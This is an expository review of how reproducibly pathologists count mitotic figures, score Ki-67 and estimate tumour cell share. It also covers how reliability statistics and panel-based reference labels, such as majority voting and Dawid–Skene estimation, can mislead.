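Mitotic figures are usually rarer than the cells that resemble them. In *Are pathologist-defined labels reproducible?*, Bertram, Veta and colleagues (2020) relabelled a well-known set of breast cancer images, using a model to search for missed cells. Their final labels mark 1,999 mitotic figures and 10,483 look-alikes. At that ratio, a reader who misses a fifth of the real figures will still overcount if they accept more than about 4 per cent of the look-alikes.

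Agreement on individual cells doesn't guarantee agreement on the score either, because errors don't cancel when one reader is consistently stricter than another. If the lenient reader marks 13 cells and the strict reader marks 10 of those 13 and no others, their F1 is 0.87, better than any pair in the Dutch study. But on the Dutch cut-offs, the lenient reader gives a score of 3 and the strict reader a score of 2. The more than threefold gap between pathologists' totals in the dog tumours suggests that real differences in strictness can be much larger.

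Even balanced errors can change the score near a cut-off, because they cancel only on average. In the tumour with 6 obvious figures and 12 doubtful cells, the two readers would give different Dutch scores about 14 per cent of the time. If the tumour had 3 obvious figures instead, the average count would be 7, at the boundary between scores 1 and 2, and the readers would disagree about the score 48 per cent of the time.

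### Other measurements of cell-level agreement

Bertram, Veta and colleagues report that readers in earlier studies disagreed on 6.4 to 68.2 per cent of labels. The range is wide partly because researchers gave readers different tasks and calculated the percentages from different totals.

The 68.2 per cent disagreement comes from a set of 23 breast cancers that two readers searched separately. Between them they marked 2,038 cells, but both marked only 649 of these, an F1 of 0.48. When Bertram, Veta and colleagues made their new labels, one pathologist searched for cells and a second classified the cells found, without seeing the first pathologist's labels. The first called 2,218 cells mitotic figures and the second 2,272, with 1,713 in common, an F1 of 0.76. The two sets include some of the same tumours. Agreement was probably higher partly because the second reader could not overlook a cell,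 though the readers were also different.

The two pathologists disagreed about 1,064 cells. This disagreement can accurately be reported as 38 per cent of the cells that either of them called a mitotic figure, or as 15 per cent of all the cells they classified. The second percentage is lower because it includes the cells that both called look-alikes, which were most of the candidates.

Readers also disagree when they do not have to search for the cells. In *The 1000 Mitoses Project* (Kendall, 2024), pathologists submitted cells they considered mitotic figures, and the whole group then judged 1,010 of these as separate image tiles. The median tile had 87.1 per cent agreement, but individual pathologists ranged from 42.0 to 95.7 per cent and kappa was only 0.284. Kappa is low partly because readers who each call 80 per cent of tiles mitotic would agree on 68 per cent of them by chance. But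 the readers still agreed only modestly about which tiles were not mitotic figures.

In *Validation of mitotic cell quantification via microscopy and multiple whole-slide scanners*, five pathologists searched 40 regions of canine melanoma, both through a microscope and on scans. Together they found 155 candidate mitotic figures, of which a consensus panel accepted 74. Most kappas in the study were "substantial" or better, so kappa can be substantial even when a panel accepts fewer than half of the candidates.

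Ganz, Marzahl and colleagues (2024), in *Information mismatch in PHH3-assisted mitosis annotation leads to interpretation shifts*, measured both kinds of agreement among 13 readers, who marked mitotic figures on the routine stain in 20 regions from four tumour types. For individual cells, they compared each reader's marks with the cells that at least half of the other twelve had marked. The average F1 was 0.53, with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.67. The ICC for the total counts was 0.90.

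This looks like an extreme case of good totals and poor agreement on cells, but the 0.90 is the reliability of the average of 13 readers' counts. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability of one reader:

ICC of the average of k readers = k × ICC of one reader / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC of one reader)

An ICC of 0.90 for the average of 13 readers corresponds to an ICC of about 0.41 for a single reader, which is poor on Koo and Li's scale. So the readers did not agree very well on the totals either.

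The largest study, *Variability Matters* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2022), covers all the cells in an image, not just the dividing ones. In it, 120 board-certified pathologists marked cells on the routine stain in 16 kinds of cancer and sorted them into types such as tumour cell, lymphocyte-like cell and fibroblast. The researchers mixed in 150 control images without telling the pathologists which ones they were. The pathologist who had labelled the most control images was the reference. Another pathologist's mark matched if it lay within 10 micrometres of one of the reference pathologist's marks and had the same type. The score was the F1 averaged over the types.

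The median pathologist scored 0.70, the lowest 0.38 and the highest 0.83. Most scores were fairly close together, but a few were much lower. Kang and colleagues also calculated kappa for each control image, using tumour cells, lymphocytes and unmatched marks as the categories. It averaged 0.43 and ranged from −0.01, no better than chance, to 0.87, so agreement between pathologists depends heavily on the image.

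Kang and colleagues scored pathologists against the one who had labelled the most images, and they acknowledge that they assumed this pathologist performed well. Labelling the most images doesn't make someone the best reader. The scores measure agreement with one person's labels, so a better pathologist would also have scored low, and some of the low scorers may have been careful readers who drew the line between cell types differently.

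### More than two readers

Researchers usually summarise agreement among more than two readers by averaging F1 over all the pairs, but very different groups can have the same average. Suppose three readers mark ten cells each and every pair shares five, so every F1 is 0.5. In one such group, all three readers mark the same five cells, and each marks five more that nobody else does. In another, each pair shares a different five, and the three readers have no cell in common. A majority vote would give a reference of 5 cells in the first group and 15 in the second.

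A multi-reader overlap index can tell these groups apart. One version starts from the average number of readers who marked each cell, over all the cells that anybody marked:

overlap = (average readers per cell − 1) / (number of readers − 1)

The overlap index is 0 if no two readers mark the same cell and 1 if all readers mark the same cells. For two readers, it equals the Jaccard index, which is the number of cells both marked divided by the number at least one marked. In the example, the first group made 30 marks on 20 cells, for an overlap of 0.25, and the second made 30 marks on 15 cells, for 0.5. Researchers can also recalculate the index without one reader, to see whether that reader lowers the group's agreement, or add a model as an extra reader.

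The pairwise figures from Veta and colleagues imply that the number of cells marked by all three readers was between 231 and 433, out of 1,111 to 1,313 marked by at least one reader. All three therefore agreed on only a fifth to a third of the marked cells.

### Does only the total matter?

Pathologists could reasonably argue that disagreement about individual cells is harmless if the total is right, because the grade uses the total and no patient's treatment depends on which cells they marked.

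The grade uses only the total, which is related to patient outcomes. In *Applicability of mitotic figure counting by deep learning* (2026), a study of 14,571 patient samples, patients with more model-counted figures per square millimetre had worse outcomes in every cancer type except colorectal cancer. That result did not require agreement on each cell. Individual marks do matter when a pathologist reviews what a model has found, because every false mark takes time to dismiss. Simmat and colleagues list clutter from false marks among the limitations of their tool.

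The reply also holds only if a total that is right overall is right for each patient. That is not true of Readers 1 and 3, whose pooled totals differ by about 1 per cent but who scored a quarter of the tumours differently. Pooled cell-level measures have the same weakness, and the clearest criticism of them comes from malaria research, where a technician or a model counts parasites in a blood sample. Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning (2022), in *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis*, imagine one patient with 50,000 parasites per microlitre and three with 300 each. An algorithm that finds every parasite in the first patient and none in the others has found 98 per cent of the parasites but diagnosed only one patient in four. They conclude that researchers should report results patient by patient and avoid F1. This is a good argument for comparing totals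 one tumour at a time, but it doesn't show that the totals are reliable.

A further assumption is that errors that cancelled in one set of samples will cancel in the next. Delahunt and colleagues consider a model that makes 100 false marks per microlitre and misses no parasites. At 10,000 parasites per microlitre, its precision is 0.99 and its total is 1 per cent too high. At 100 parasites per microlitre, the level that a clinic needs to detect, its precision is 0.5 and its total is twice the true count. If the false-mark rate were the same in every sample, researchers could subtract it, as *Fully-automated patient-level malaria assessment on field-prepared thin blood film microscopy images* (2019) does with the expected rate. Subtraction does not remove the variation in the rate from one sample to the next, which matters most when there are few parasites. The same should apply to tumours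 with few mitotic figures, where a few false marks can raise the score from 1 to 2.

A model can report the correct total even when it has identified some of the wrong cells, which is the best reason to measure cell-level agreement even if only the total will be used. If a sample contains 10 mitotic figures, a model that reports 10 may have found all of them, or it may have missed 5 and counted 5 look-alikes. In the second case, the total is correct only because the errors cancel out, and they might not do so with a different tumour, laboratory or scanner.

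Simmat and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. Their model had an F1 of only 0.34 against expert labels, yet its mitotic scores had an ICC of 0.644 with those of experts, compared with 0.716 between pathologists working without it. They argue that precision and recall are misleading when the labels themselves are unreliable, and that agreement on scores better shows whether a model is useful. Several of them work for the company that developed the model, but the argument has some merit, since the experts may have missed some mitotic figures.

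However, the ICCs are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from two different studies and the confidence interval for the pathologists runs from 0.531 to 0.833. Also, when most tumours are far from a cut-off, a lot of miscounting can occur without changing a score that has only three levels. The model's score agreement could therefore mean that the labels were poor, or that many of its errors cancelled or were too small to change a score. To find out which, researchers would need to have the model's disputed marks re-examined and then test it on tumours with many more look-alikes per mitotic figure.

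## Why reliability figures differ between cell types and studies

An intraclass correlation (ICC) depends on the tumours in a study as well as on the readers. Suppose readers measure the Ki-67 index with an error whose standard deviation is 3 percentage points. If the tumours' true values have a standard deviation of 30 points, the ICC is 900 / (900 + 9), or 0.99. If the tumours are more alike, with a standard deviation of 5 points, it is 25 / (25 + 9), or 0.74. On Koo and Li's scale the first result is excellent and the second moderate, although each patient's result is equally uncertain in both cases.

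A gap between two published ICCs can therefore mean that one kind of cell is harder to judge, that the readers in one study followed a stricter protocol, or only that the cases in one study were more alike. If a study reports how much its cases varied, rearranging the ICC formula gives the size of the readers' error in the original units:

error SD = case SD × √((1 − ICC) / ICC)

This is usually the better figure to compare, because it does not look smaller when a study includes cases with very high or very low counts.

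### The same readers in mixed and uniform groups

The four pathologists in the study by Teoman and colleagues, whose ICC for the Ki-67 index was 0.998, read 63 lung neuroendocrine tumours. This family of cancers runs from slow-growing typical carcinoids, through atypical carcinoids, to aggressive large cell carcinomas. The ICC was lower within each type than over all 63 tumours:

| Tumours | Number | Range of Ki-67 index | ICC (95% interval) | Estimated reader error (SD) |
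|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical carcinoid | 29 | 0.55–7.75% | 0.958 (0.915–0.977) | 0.3 points |
| Atypical carcinoid | 13 | 11–21.5% | 0.840 (0.760–0.902) | 1.4 points |
| Large cell carcinoma | 21 | 35.2–85% | 0.977 (0.956–0.988) | 2.2 points |
| All | 63 | 0.55–85% | 0.998 (0.996–0.998) | 1.3 points |

The last column applies the formula above to the spread of each group. The figure for atypical carcinoids is the roughest. Teoman and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.63 for them, the same as for typical carcinoids, but 13 values ranging from 11 to 21.5 must have a standard deviation of at least 2.1. The estimate therefore uses a value of about 3, which is typical for 13 values over that range.

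The ICC was much higher for large cell carcinomas than for atypical carcinoids because the large cell carcinomas differed more from one another. The readers' error was probably smaller for the atypical carcinoids. Over all 63 tumours the index had a standard deviation of roughly 29 points, so reader errors of 1 or 2 points barely lower the ICC. Most of this spread comes from differences between tumour types, which pathologists can usually tell apart without a Ki-67 count. The ICC of 0.998 therefore mainly shows that four readers can distinguish an index of 2 per cent from one of 60.

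For a patient near a cut-off, the 0.840 is much more informative, and the error in points is more informative still. Teoman and colleagues treat an index below 10 per cent as low and one from 10 to 25 per cent as intermediate. With a reader error of 1.4 points, a tumour with a true index of 11 per cent would be classed as low about a quarter of the time. The risk of misclassification could be higher, because the study does not state whether its ICCs describe one reader or the average of four. If they describe the average, a single reader's ICC for atypical carcinoids would be only about 0.57, the error would double, and the same tumour would be classed as low more than a third of the time. Differences in the choice of hotspot would increase the risk further.

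Researchers can also correct an ICC for an unusual mix of cases. *An international reproducibility study validating quantitative determination of ERBB2, ESR1, PGR* tested a laboratory assay that measures the activity of four genes in breast cancer, including the gene for Ki-67. The researchers recalculated the ICCs using the error variance from their own study and the variance between patients from a trial with 769 breast cancers. The ICCs barely changed, so the choice of samples had not inflated them. Few studies of cell counts make this check.

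### Protocol and training: the Ki67 Working Group

The International Ki67 in Breast Cancer Working Group ran the longest series of studies on whether training and a common protocol make readers agree. In its first study, eight experienced laboratories each used their own method to score 100 breast cancers. The tumours were on tissue microarrays, slides that hold small cores from many tumours, so readers had very little choice of area. Laboratories that scored the same cases on three different days got consistent results (ICC 0.94), but agreement between laboratories was lower (0.71). The average Ki67 index over the same 100 tumours was 7.1 per cent in one laboratory and 23.9 per cent in another.

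The ICC of 0.71 came from slides that one laboratory had stained. When each laboratory stained its own slides, the ICC fell to 0.59. The tumours and laboratories were the same, so the difference is probably due to staining, though the intervals around the two figures overlap.

Polley, Leung and colleagues (2015), in *An international study to increase concordance in Ki67 scoring*, taught 16 laboratories a single scoring method. Each laboratory practised on 18 web-based images and compared its scores with reference scores, while software tracked which cells it had counted. The laboratories then scored 50 new cores. Later studies in the series used needle biopsies and whole sections, on which readers have to choose where to count. Leung, Nielsen and colleagues covered biopsies in *Analytical validation of a standardized scoring protocol for Ki67* (2016) and whole sections in *Analytical validation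 of a standardized scoring protocol for Ki67 immunohistochemistry* (2019). In each of these studies, a single laboratory stained all the slides.

| Material | Participants | Tumours | Method | ICC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue cores | 8 laboratories | 100 | Each laboratory's own | 0.71 (0.47–0.78) |
| Tissue cores | 16 laboratories | 50 | Common method after calibration | 0.94 (0.90–0.97) |
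| Needle biopsies | 22 laboratories | 30 | Global | 0.87 (0.81–0.93) |
| Needle biopsies | 22 laboratories | 30 | Hotspot | 0.84 (0.77–0.92) |
| Whole sections | 23 pathologists | 30 | Global, weighted | 0.87 (0.80–0.93) |
| Whole sections | 23 pathologists | 30 | Hotspot | 0.83 (0.74–0.90) |

In the global method, the reader estimates how much of the tumour has high, medium, low or negligible staining, chooses up to four fields to represent that mixture, and counts up to 100 tumour nuclei in each. The weighted version adjusts the result for the area each staining level covers. In the hotspot method, the reader counts up to 500 nuclei in the field that seems to have the most staining.

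The rise from 0.71 to 0.94 is too large to be chance, and it brought agreement between laboratories up to the level previously seen within a single laboratory. But calibration may not explain the whole rise, because the second study had different tumours, twice as many laboratories and no untrained group for comparison. During the practice exercise, the average laboratory's largest error fell from about a threefold difference from the reference to a twofold one, but this improvement was not statistically significant (P = 0.06). The shared method may have helped as much as the practice.

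The later fall from 0.94 to 0.87 is to be expected when readers have to choose an area, although the tumours changed here too. Hotspot scores had slightly lower ICCs than global scores in both studies. The intervals overlap so much that neither study shows a real difference on its own, but a difference is plausible because a global score averages several fields, so an unusual field affects it less. On one biopsy, two laboratories chose hotspots in nearly the same place but scored them at 8.6 and 26 per cent.

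The group decided in advance that the lower end of the ICC's interval should exceed 0.8. In the biopsy study, the unweighted global method met this target, while the weighted one narrowly missed it at 0.7999. In the whole-section study, the paper describes a lower end of 0.799 as marginally meeting the target. The methods differ so little that whether each one met the target matters much less than the size of its ICC.

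In *An international multicenter study to evaluate reproducibility of automated scoring*, Rimm, Leung and colleagues report how 14 laboratories later scored the same 30 biopsies with software instead of by eye. Each laboratory used its own scanner and program, with no common instructions. The ICC was 0.83 (0.73–0.91) for the average index and 0.63 (0.44–0.80) for the highest-scoring field. One laboratory had departed from its own procedures, and the ICCs rose to 0.86 and 0.76 after it corrected its data, so a single outlying laboratory can noticeably lower an ICC. The gap between average and maximum was much larger than it was for readers, and the mix of cases cannot explain the gap because the tumours were the same.

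### Disagreement around the cut-offs

The scores behind the ICC of 0.87 included large disagreements. In the whole-section study, Leung and colleagues list every reader's score for every tumour and group the scores as below 10 per cent, 10 to 20 per cent and above 20 per cent. With the weighted global method, all 23 readers put the tumour in the same category in only seven of 30 cases, and in nine cases their scores covered all three categories. Two readers who scored the same physical slide gave 4 and 21 per cent. Another tumour, with a median score of 14 per cent, received scores from 8 to 36 per cent.

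The pattern was the same in the biopsies. Nineteen of the 30 had at least one laboratory's score between 10 and 20 per cent, but none had all its scores in that range. Above about 35 per cent, the laboratories all agreed on the category. Leung and colleagues examined individual fields and found several reasons for the largest discrepancies. Some laboratories had counted cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts, or cells of the supporting tissue, and others needed to recalibrate. These errors are avoidable, but it is harder to prevent two readers from choosing different hotspots, or from counting different parts of a field where the stained cells are unevenly spread. Much of the remaining variation came from readers who scored consistently high or low, which regular quality checks could reduce.

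Putting scores into categories makes these disagreements visible. Rimm and colleagues report a kappa of 0.60 for the visual global scores whose ICC was 0.87, and 0.54 for the hotspot scores. Kappa also depends on the cases, because readers are more likely to disagree when many tumours are near a cut-off. *Standardization for Ki-67 Assessment in Moderately Differentiated Breast Cancer* covered only tumours of intermediate grade and compared seven ways of scoring them, by microscope and by image analysis. The highest kappa was 0.58, for readers working individually at a microscope with a cut-off of 14 per cent, and agreement was lower at 20 per cent. These low values accurately reflect agreement for the patients for whom a Ki-67 result would be most useful, but they can't be compared with a kappa from a sample of all breast cancers.

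These studies also leave out much of what happens in ordinary laboratories, where staining varies and readers have had no common training. In *Reproducibility of Immunohistochemical Testing of Estrogen Receptors, Progesterone Receptors*, ten Vietnamese laboratories tested the same breast cancers on two occasions. They gave identical Ki-67 results for 13 of 36 cases (weighted kappa 0.215). Results for HER2, a cell-surface protein that determines whether some drugs will work, matched in 29 of 40 cases (kappa 0.628).

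In 2021 the Working Group responded to the problem of the middle range by recommending cut-offs at its two ends. According to *Evaluation of the international Ki67 working group cut point recommendations*, the group considers an index of 5 per cent or less, or 30 per cent or more, good enough to help decide about chemotherapy in certain early breast cancers. The whole-section study suggests that these cut-offs are sensible. Readers still disagreed about whether some tumours were above or below 5 per cent, but with the weighted global method no tumour received one score of 5 per cent or less and another of 30 or more. A reader's error might therefore move a patient into the undecided group, but would rarely reverse the advice. However, Ki-67 then gives no guidance for the many patients in between. American regulators approved a Ki-67 test in 2021 for choosing patients for a class of drugs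 that block cell division, and dropped the testing requirement in 2023.

### Estimating the share of tumour cells

Genetic tests for lung cancer generally need a sample with at least 20 to 30 per cent tumour cells. If the true share is lower, the test can miss a mutation that would have changed the treatment. A pathologist usually estimates the share by eye, because a sample can contain hundreds of thousands of cells.

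Hatanaka, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Tumor Cell Proportion Assessment in Advanced Non-Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, tested estimates of the share of tumor cells in ordinary practice in the Japanese ASTRAL study. Pathologists at 11 hospitals estimated this share in samples from 204 patients. A committee of three specialists then estimated it from scans of the same slides, and a model calculated it by classifying individual cells.

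| Comparison | ICC (95% interval) | Differed by more than 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Local pathologists and committee | 0.588 (0.483–0.674) | 41 of 204 |
| Model and committee | 0.652 (0.548–0.733) | 35 of 204 |
| Model and local pathologists | 0.465 (0.279–0.604) | 45 of 204 |

The model's ICC with the committee was the highest, but its interval overlaps heavily with that of the local pathologists, so the study does not show that the model agreed better. The committee was also a somewhat uncertain standard. Before meeting to discuss the samples, its three specialists had all given the same value for only 7 of the 204, and three different values for 107. They chose from a scale with steps of 5 or 10 points, so many of these differences may have been small.

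Local pathologists estimated a higher share of tumour cells than the committee in half the samples and a lower share in about a third. Hatanaka and colleagues suspect that many pathologists judge how much of the area the tumour covers instead of the fraction of cells that are tumour cells. If a tumour cell takes up four times the area of a lymphocyte, then in a mix of 50 tumour cells and 150 lymphocytes, the tumour cells make up 57 per cent of the cell area but only 25 per cent of the cells. In one sample the local estimate was 80 per cent, the committee's 20 per cent and the model's 25 per cent. An overestimate of that size would lead a laboratory to trust a negative genetic test that it should doubt.

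ASTRAL had no count of every cell to compare the estimates with. An earlier test of the same model, which Hatanaka and colleagues summarise, had one for small regions from 41 lung cancers. A program picked a random square 0.4 millimetres wide from each tumour, and 13 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in each square by eye. Three of them then labelled every cell in the squares as tumour, non-tumour or indistinguishable, about 40,000 labels in all, and a majority rule decided each cell's final label.

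The pathologists' estimates were off by 13.2 percentage points on average and the model's by 10.9, a small but statistically significant difference. For one square, the estimates ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. The pathologists struggled most with damaged tissue, where the edges of nuclei were unclear, while the model tended to miss small tumour cells scattered among large ones. The comparison slightly favoured the model because the researchers used the reference labels to remove indistinguishable cells from its count, while the pathologists had to recognise and ignore those cells themselves. In one square, almost half the cells were indistinguishable, so even counting every cell leaves some doubt about the true share.

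Training has helped less here than it seems to have for Ki-67. In a study by Carretero-Barrio and colleagues, cited by Hatanaka and colleagues, training raised the ICC between pathologists from 0.09 to 0.24, which is still poor. Most of the disagreement came from subjective steps such as outlining the tumour. Mikubo and colleagues had better results with a programme that included sample images, expert estimates and detailed instructions.

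### Which counts are more reliable

The most dependable of these measurements is a Ki-67 index from trained readers who count several hundred cells in a marked area of a well-stained slide. In the lung study, these readers were probably off by a few points at most. Readers who estimated the share of tumour cells in a marked square were off by 13 points on average. The squares varied about as much as the 63 lung tumours did (a standard deviation of 29 points), so the mix of cases does not explain the difference in error.

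Part of the difference comes from protocol. The Ki-67 readers counted cells, while the others estimated by eye, and formal counting was also more consistent than estimating in the Working Group's first study. The rest probably comes from the task. An antibody stain separates most cells into brown and blue, but on the routine stain a reader has to decide from shape alone whether a cell belongs to the tumour.

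Mitotic figures on the routine stain are also harder to count than Ki-67-positive cells, because there are few of them and many other cells look similar. When 23 pathologists counted mitotic figures in the same area of canine tumours, the coefficient of variation was 51 per cent. For the breast cancer with a median Ki-67 index of 14 per cent, the 23 readers' scores had a coefficient of variation of about 40 per cent, even though they chose their own fields. This comparison is rough because the tumours came from different species and the Ki-67 figure comes from a single breast tumour. Pathologists agreed more closely on mitotic counts with PHH3, which is better evidence that the stain matters.

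It is unclear whether mitotic counts are more or less reliable than estimates of the percentage of tumour cells. An error of 13 percentage points is modest when 80 per cent of the cells are tumour cells, but serious near the 20 per cent minimum for a genetic test. Similarly, a few miscounted mitotic figures matter mainly near a cut-off.

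## Reference standards made by panels of readers

To test a model cell by cell, researchers need one label for each cell, so they combine the labels from a panel of readers. The method they use determines what happens to disputed cells, which can be more than half of all the cells that at least one reader marked.

According to Bertram, Veta and colleagues, a single pathologist labelled the first public set of mitotic figures, made for a 2012 competition, in images from five breast cancers. This kind of reference is reliable only if one person's mistakes are too few to matter, and a model trained on the same person's labels can score well by learning their habits. For *How Many Annotators Do We Need?* (2020), Wilm, Bertram and colleagues had twelve veterinary pathologists mark mitotic figures in the same regions of 50 canine mast cell tumours. Compared with the majority of the twelve, individual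 readers had F1 scores from 0.64 to 0.85, with a median of 0.77. These scores are slightly inflated because each reader's own marks counted towards the majority.

### Majority voting

In a majority vote, a cell goes into the reference if more than half of the readers marked it. The rule gives every reader the same weight, and it works best when readers make their mistakes independently. If each of three independent readers accepts a particular cell with probability p, the chance that at least two accept it is

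P(accepted) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three readers vote independently and each has an 80 per cent chance of accepting a fairly clear mitotic figure, the majority will accept it about 90 per cent of the time. With five readers, this rises to 94 per cent. But a hard figure, perhaps a small or blurred one, might have only a 40 per cent chance with each reader. A majority of three readers would then accept it 35 per cent of the time, a majority of five 32 per cent and a majority of eleven 25 per cent. Adding readers makes the vote more likely to give the answer that most readers would give, and for the hard figure that answer is wrong.

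The same calculation applies to look-alikes, cells that resemble the type being counted. If three readers each independently accept a look-alike 10 per cent of the time, their majority vote accepts it 3 per cent of the time. If each accepts it 60 per cent of the time, the vote accepts it 65 per cent of the time. Voting therefore reduces errors that each reader makes only occasionally, but slightly increases those that each reader makes more often than not.

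It can also make the total too low. Take a region with ten real figures, five clear (80 per cent) and five hard (40 per cent), and 40 look-alikes that each reader accepts 10 per cent of the time. On average:

| | Real figures accepted | Look-alikes accepted | Total | Cells labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Vote of three | 6.2 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Vote of five | 6.3 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

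The vote of five halves the number of wrong labels but makes the count less accurate. A single reader's four misses and four false marks cancel out in the count, while the vote removes nearly all the false marks but hardly any of the misses, so its count is too low. The vote is better here for labeling individual cells, but a single reader is better if only the count matters.

Osinski, Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Comparison of IHC-to-H&E Registration vs H&E-Only Ground Truth Methodologies* that pathologists' consensus on the routine stain tends to leave cells out, and their lymphocyte results may show this. Three pathologists labelled cells on the routine stain in 277 fields from 60 lung cancers, and the researchers took a vote among labels within 3 micrometres of one another. A model found 27.7 per cent more cells than this consensus. On 46 other slides, where the reference came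 from an antibody stain, the difference was only 2.75 per cent.

The conclusion is plausible, because the pathologists' F1 for lymphocytes on the routine stain was only 0.58, so many cells must have had just one vote. But the evidence comes from a conference abstract by Tempus, a company that develops AI for cancer care. The two references covered different slides, and the model had learned from stain-derived labels, so it would tend to match that kind of reference anyway. The 3-micrometre rule may also have lowered the consensus, since two readers can easily click on opposite sides of the same nucleus.

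*Crowdsourcing enables robust cell annotation for breast cancer pathology* (Klöckner, Cesur and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a majority vote does not remove errors that readers share. In the study, 280 people played a phone game in which they sorted cells from breast cancer images into tumour cells, lymphocytes and fibroblasts. Eleven players were pathologists, 42 had some experience and 227 had none. The reference came from two pathologists who could also see which proteins each cell contained. The majority votes of the three groups matched it for 82, 83 and 83 per cent of cells respectively.

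All three groups often mistook fibroblasts for tumour cells, and their F1 for fibroblasts was between 0.41 and 0.47. The inexperienced group did no better even with a median of 16 votes per cell. The pathologists agreed with one another more than the inexperienced players did (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.68 against 0.53) but were barely more accurate. The game had no category for other kinds of cell, which may have hidden some of the pathologists' advantage. A model trained on the inexperienced players' votes classified 82 per cent of cells correctly, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the protein-based labels.

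### Settling disagreements

Many panels save time by asking a third reader to judge only the cells on which the first two disagree. If the third reader cannot see the earlier labels, this gives the same result as a majority vote of three, because two matching labels already decide the vote. It also has the same weakness with figures that are hard to classify. But a third reader who knows that every cell in the batch is disputed may judge differently than in an ordinary search.

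The readers who settle disputes can decide much of the reference. For a set of breast cancer images released in 2014, a third pathologist settled the disagreements between two others. Bertram, Veta and colleagues count 1,014 cells that at least one pathologist had called a mitosis or probable mitosis. All the pathologists agreed on 317 of them, but the final reference contained 749. In the set of 23 breast cancers with 68.2 per cent disagreement, a second pair of pathologists accepted 508 of the 1,389 disputed cells, and those 508 make up 44 per cent of the mitotic figures in that reference.

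The original readers can instead discuss the disputed cells until they agree. Unlike a vote, discussion lets a reader who overlooked a cell or clicked the wrong button correct the mistake. It assumes that the better argument wins, not the more senior or more confident person. When Bertram, Veta and colleagues relabelled a larger set that included these 23 cancers, their two pathologists re-examined 1,064 disputed cells together and accepted about 185, or 17 per cent. The earlier second pair had accepted 37 per cent. The two sets of disputed cells differed, so this is only weak evidence that discussion made readers stricter.

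The results of discussion are also hard to reproduce. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), one radiologist and two trainees independently graded knee X-rays for osteoarthritis on a five-point scale, with a kappa of only 0.181. They then discussed the images on which they disagreed about whether the disease was present. Images with identical sets of initial grades sometimes received different final grades. Unless researchers also publish the separate labels, users of the reference can't tell which labels were unanimous from the start and which were settled by discussion.

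### Averages and statistical estimates

If only the count matters, researchers can average the readers' totals. This assumes that the readers' errors scatter around the true count. If each reader's count has an error with a standard deviation of 3 mitotic figures, the average of three independent readers has an error with a standard deviation of 3/√3, or about 1.7. If all three readers also miss the same two hard-to-see figures, averaging does not correct that undercount.

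Averaging several readers' counts can improve reliability a lot when single readers are unreliable. In the study by Ganz and colleagues, which had 13 readers, the estimated ICC for one reader's count was 0.41. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three such counts would have an ICC of 0.68. But an average doesn't show which cells are mitotic figures, so it can't be used to calculate a model's precision or recall.

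Voting and averaging give a careless reader as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each reader's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. Their example was errors in patient records. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe the model in general form. It assumes that every item has one true category and that every reader has a table of probabilities for how they label items of each category. It also assumes that a reader's label depends only on the true category and that reader's table.

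The calculation can start from a majority vote. It treats the vote as true and works out how often each reader accepts real figures and look-alikes. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each cell is a mitotic figure, and repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. For one cell, the probability is

P(figure) = π × a / (π × a + (1 − π) × b)

where π is the share of candidate cells that are mitotic figures, a is the probability that a real figure would receive the labels this cell received, and b is the same probability for a look-alike.

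Suppose 30 per cent of the candidate cells are real mitotic figures. Reader A accepts 90 per cent of real figures and 5 per cent of look-alikes, while readers B and C each accept 60 per cent and 30 per cent. The chance that only A marks a cell is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if it is real and 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 if it is a look-alike, so a cell marked only by A has a 72 per cent chance of being real. If B and C mark a cell and A does not, the chance that it is real is 15 per cent. A majority vote would reject the first cell and accept the second.

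Dawid and Skene's method often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which Pullin and colleagues consider implausible for real readers. Their software avoids this by starting from the assumption that readers are right 60 per cent of the time, and gives that assumption about as much weight as eight labels per reader in each category.

Warfield, Zou and Wells (2004), in *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)*, used the same approach for outlines that readers draw on medical images. Their algorithm estimates the true outline and each reader's performance together, and accounts for neighbouring pixels usually belonging to the same structure. *Label Fusion Strategy Selection*, a comparison of ways to combine outlines, reports that STAPLE gives much better results when applied only to disputed pixels. A likely reason is that large areas of obvious background make every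 reader look almost perfect at recognising pixels outside the structure. STAPLE is better suited to references that outline nuclei or areas of tumour than to those that mark each mitotic figure with a point.

These methods can correct for one reader's habits, but their main assumption is that readers' mistakes are independent once the true category is fixed, and this fails when readers share errors. Suppose half the real figures are clear and half are hard, and each reader accepts 80 per cent of the clear ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones, as above. Each reader then accepts 60 per cent overall. If their errors were independent, two readers would both accept 36 per cent of the figures, but they both accept 40 per cent because they find the same figures hard. In the calculation, the extra agreement counts as evidence that the readers are accurate.

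*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) used simulated patients and four diagnostic tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed independent errors overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by a median of 0.094, and by almost 0.4 in the worst cases. A standard check for shared errors identified the right pair of tests only 12 per cent of the time and wrongly identified the other two 65 per cent of the time.

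Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, gives an example in which 666 people took three hearing tests and their true hearing status was known. The tests wrongly indicated a problem in 36 to 54 per cent of people with normal hearing. A latent class model, fitted without the true status, estimated 13 to 31 per cent. It also underestimated how often each test missed a real problem. Spencer's explanation is that the model finds whichever two groups of people best explain the pattern of test results, rather than estimating the true condition, so the tests look good at identifying those groups.

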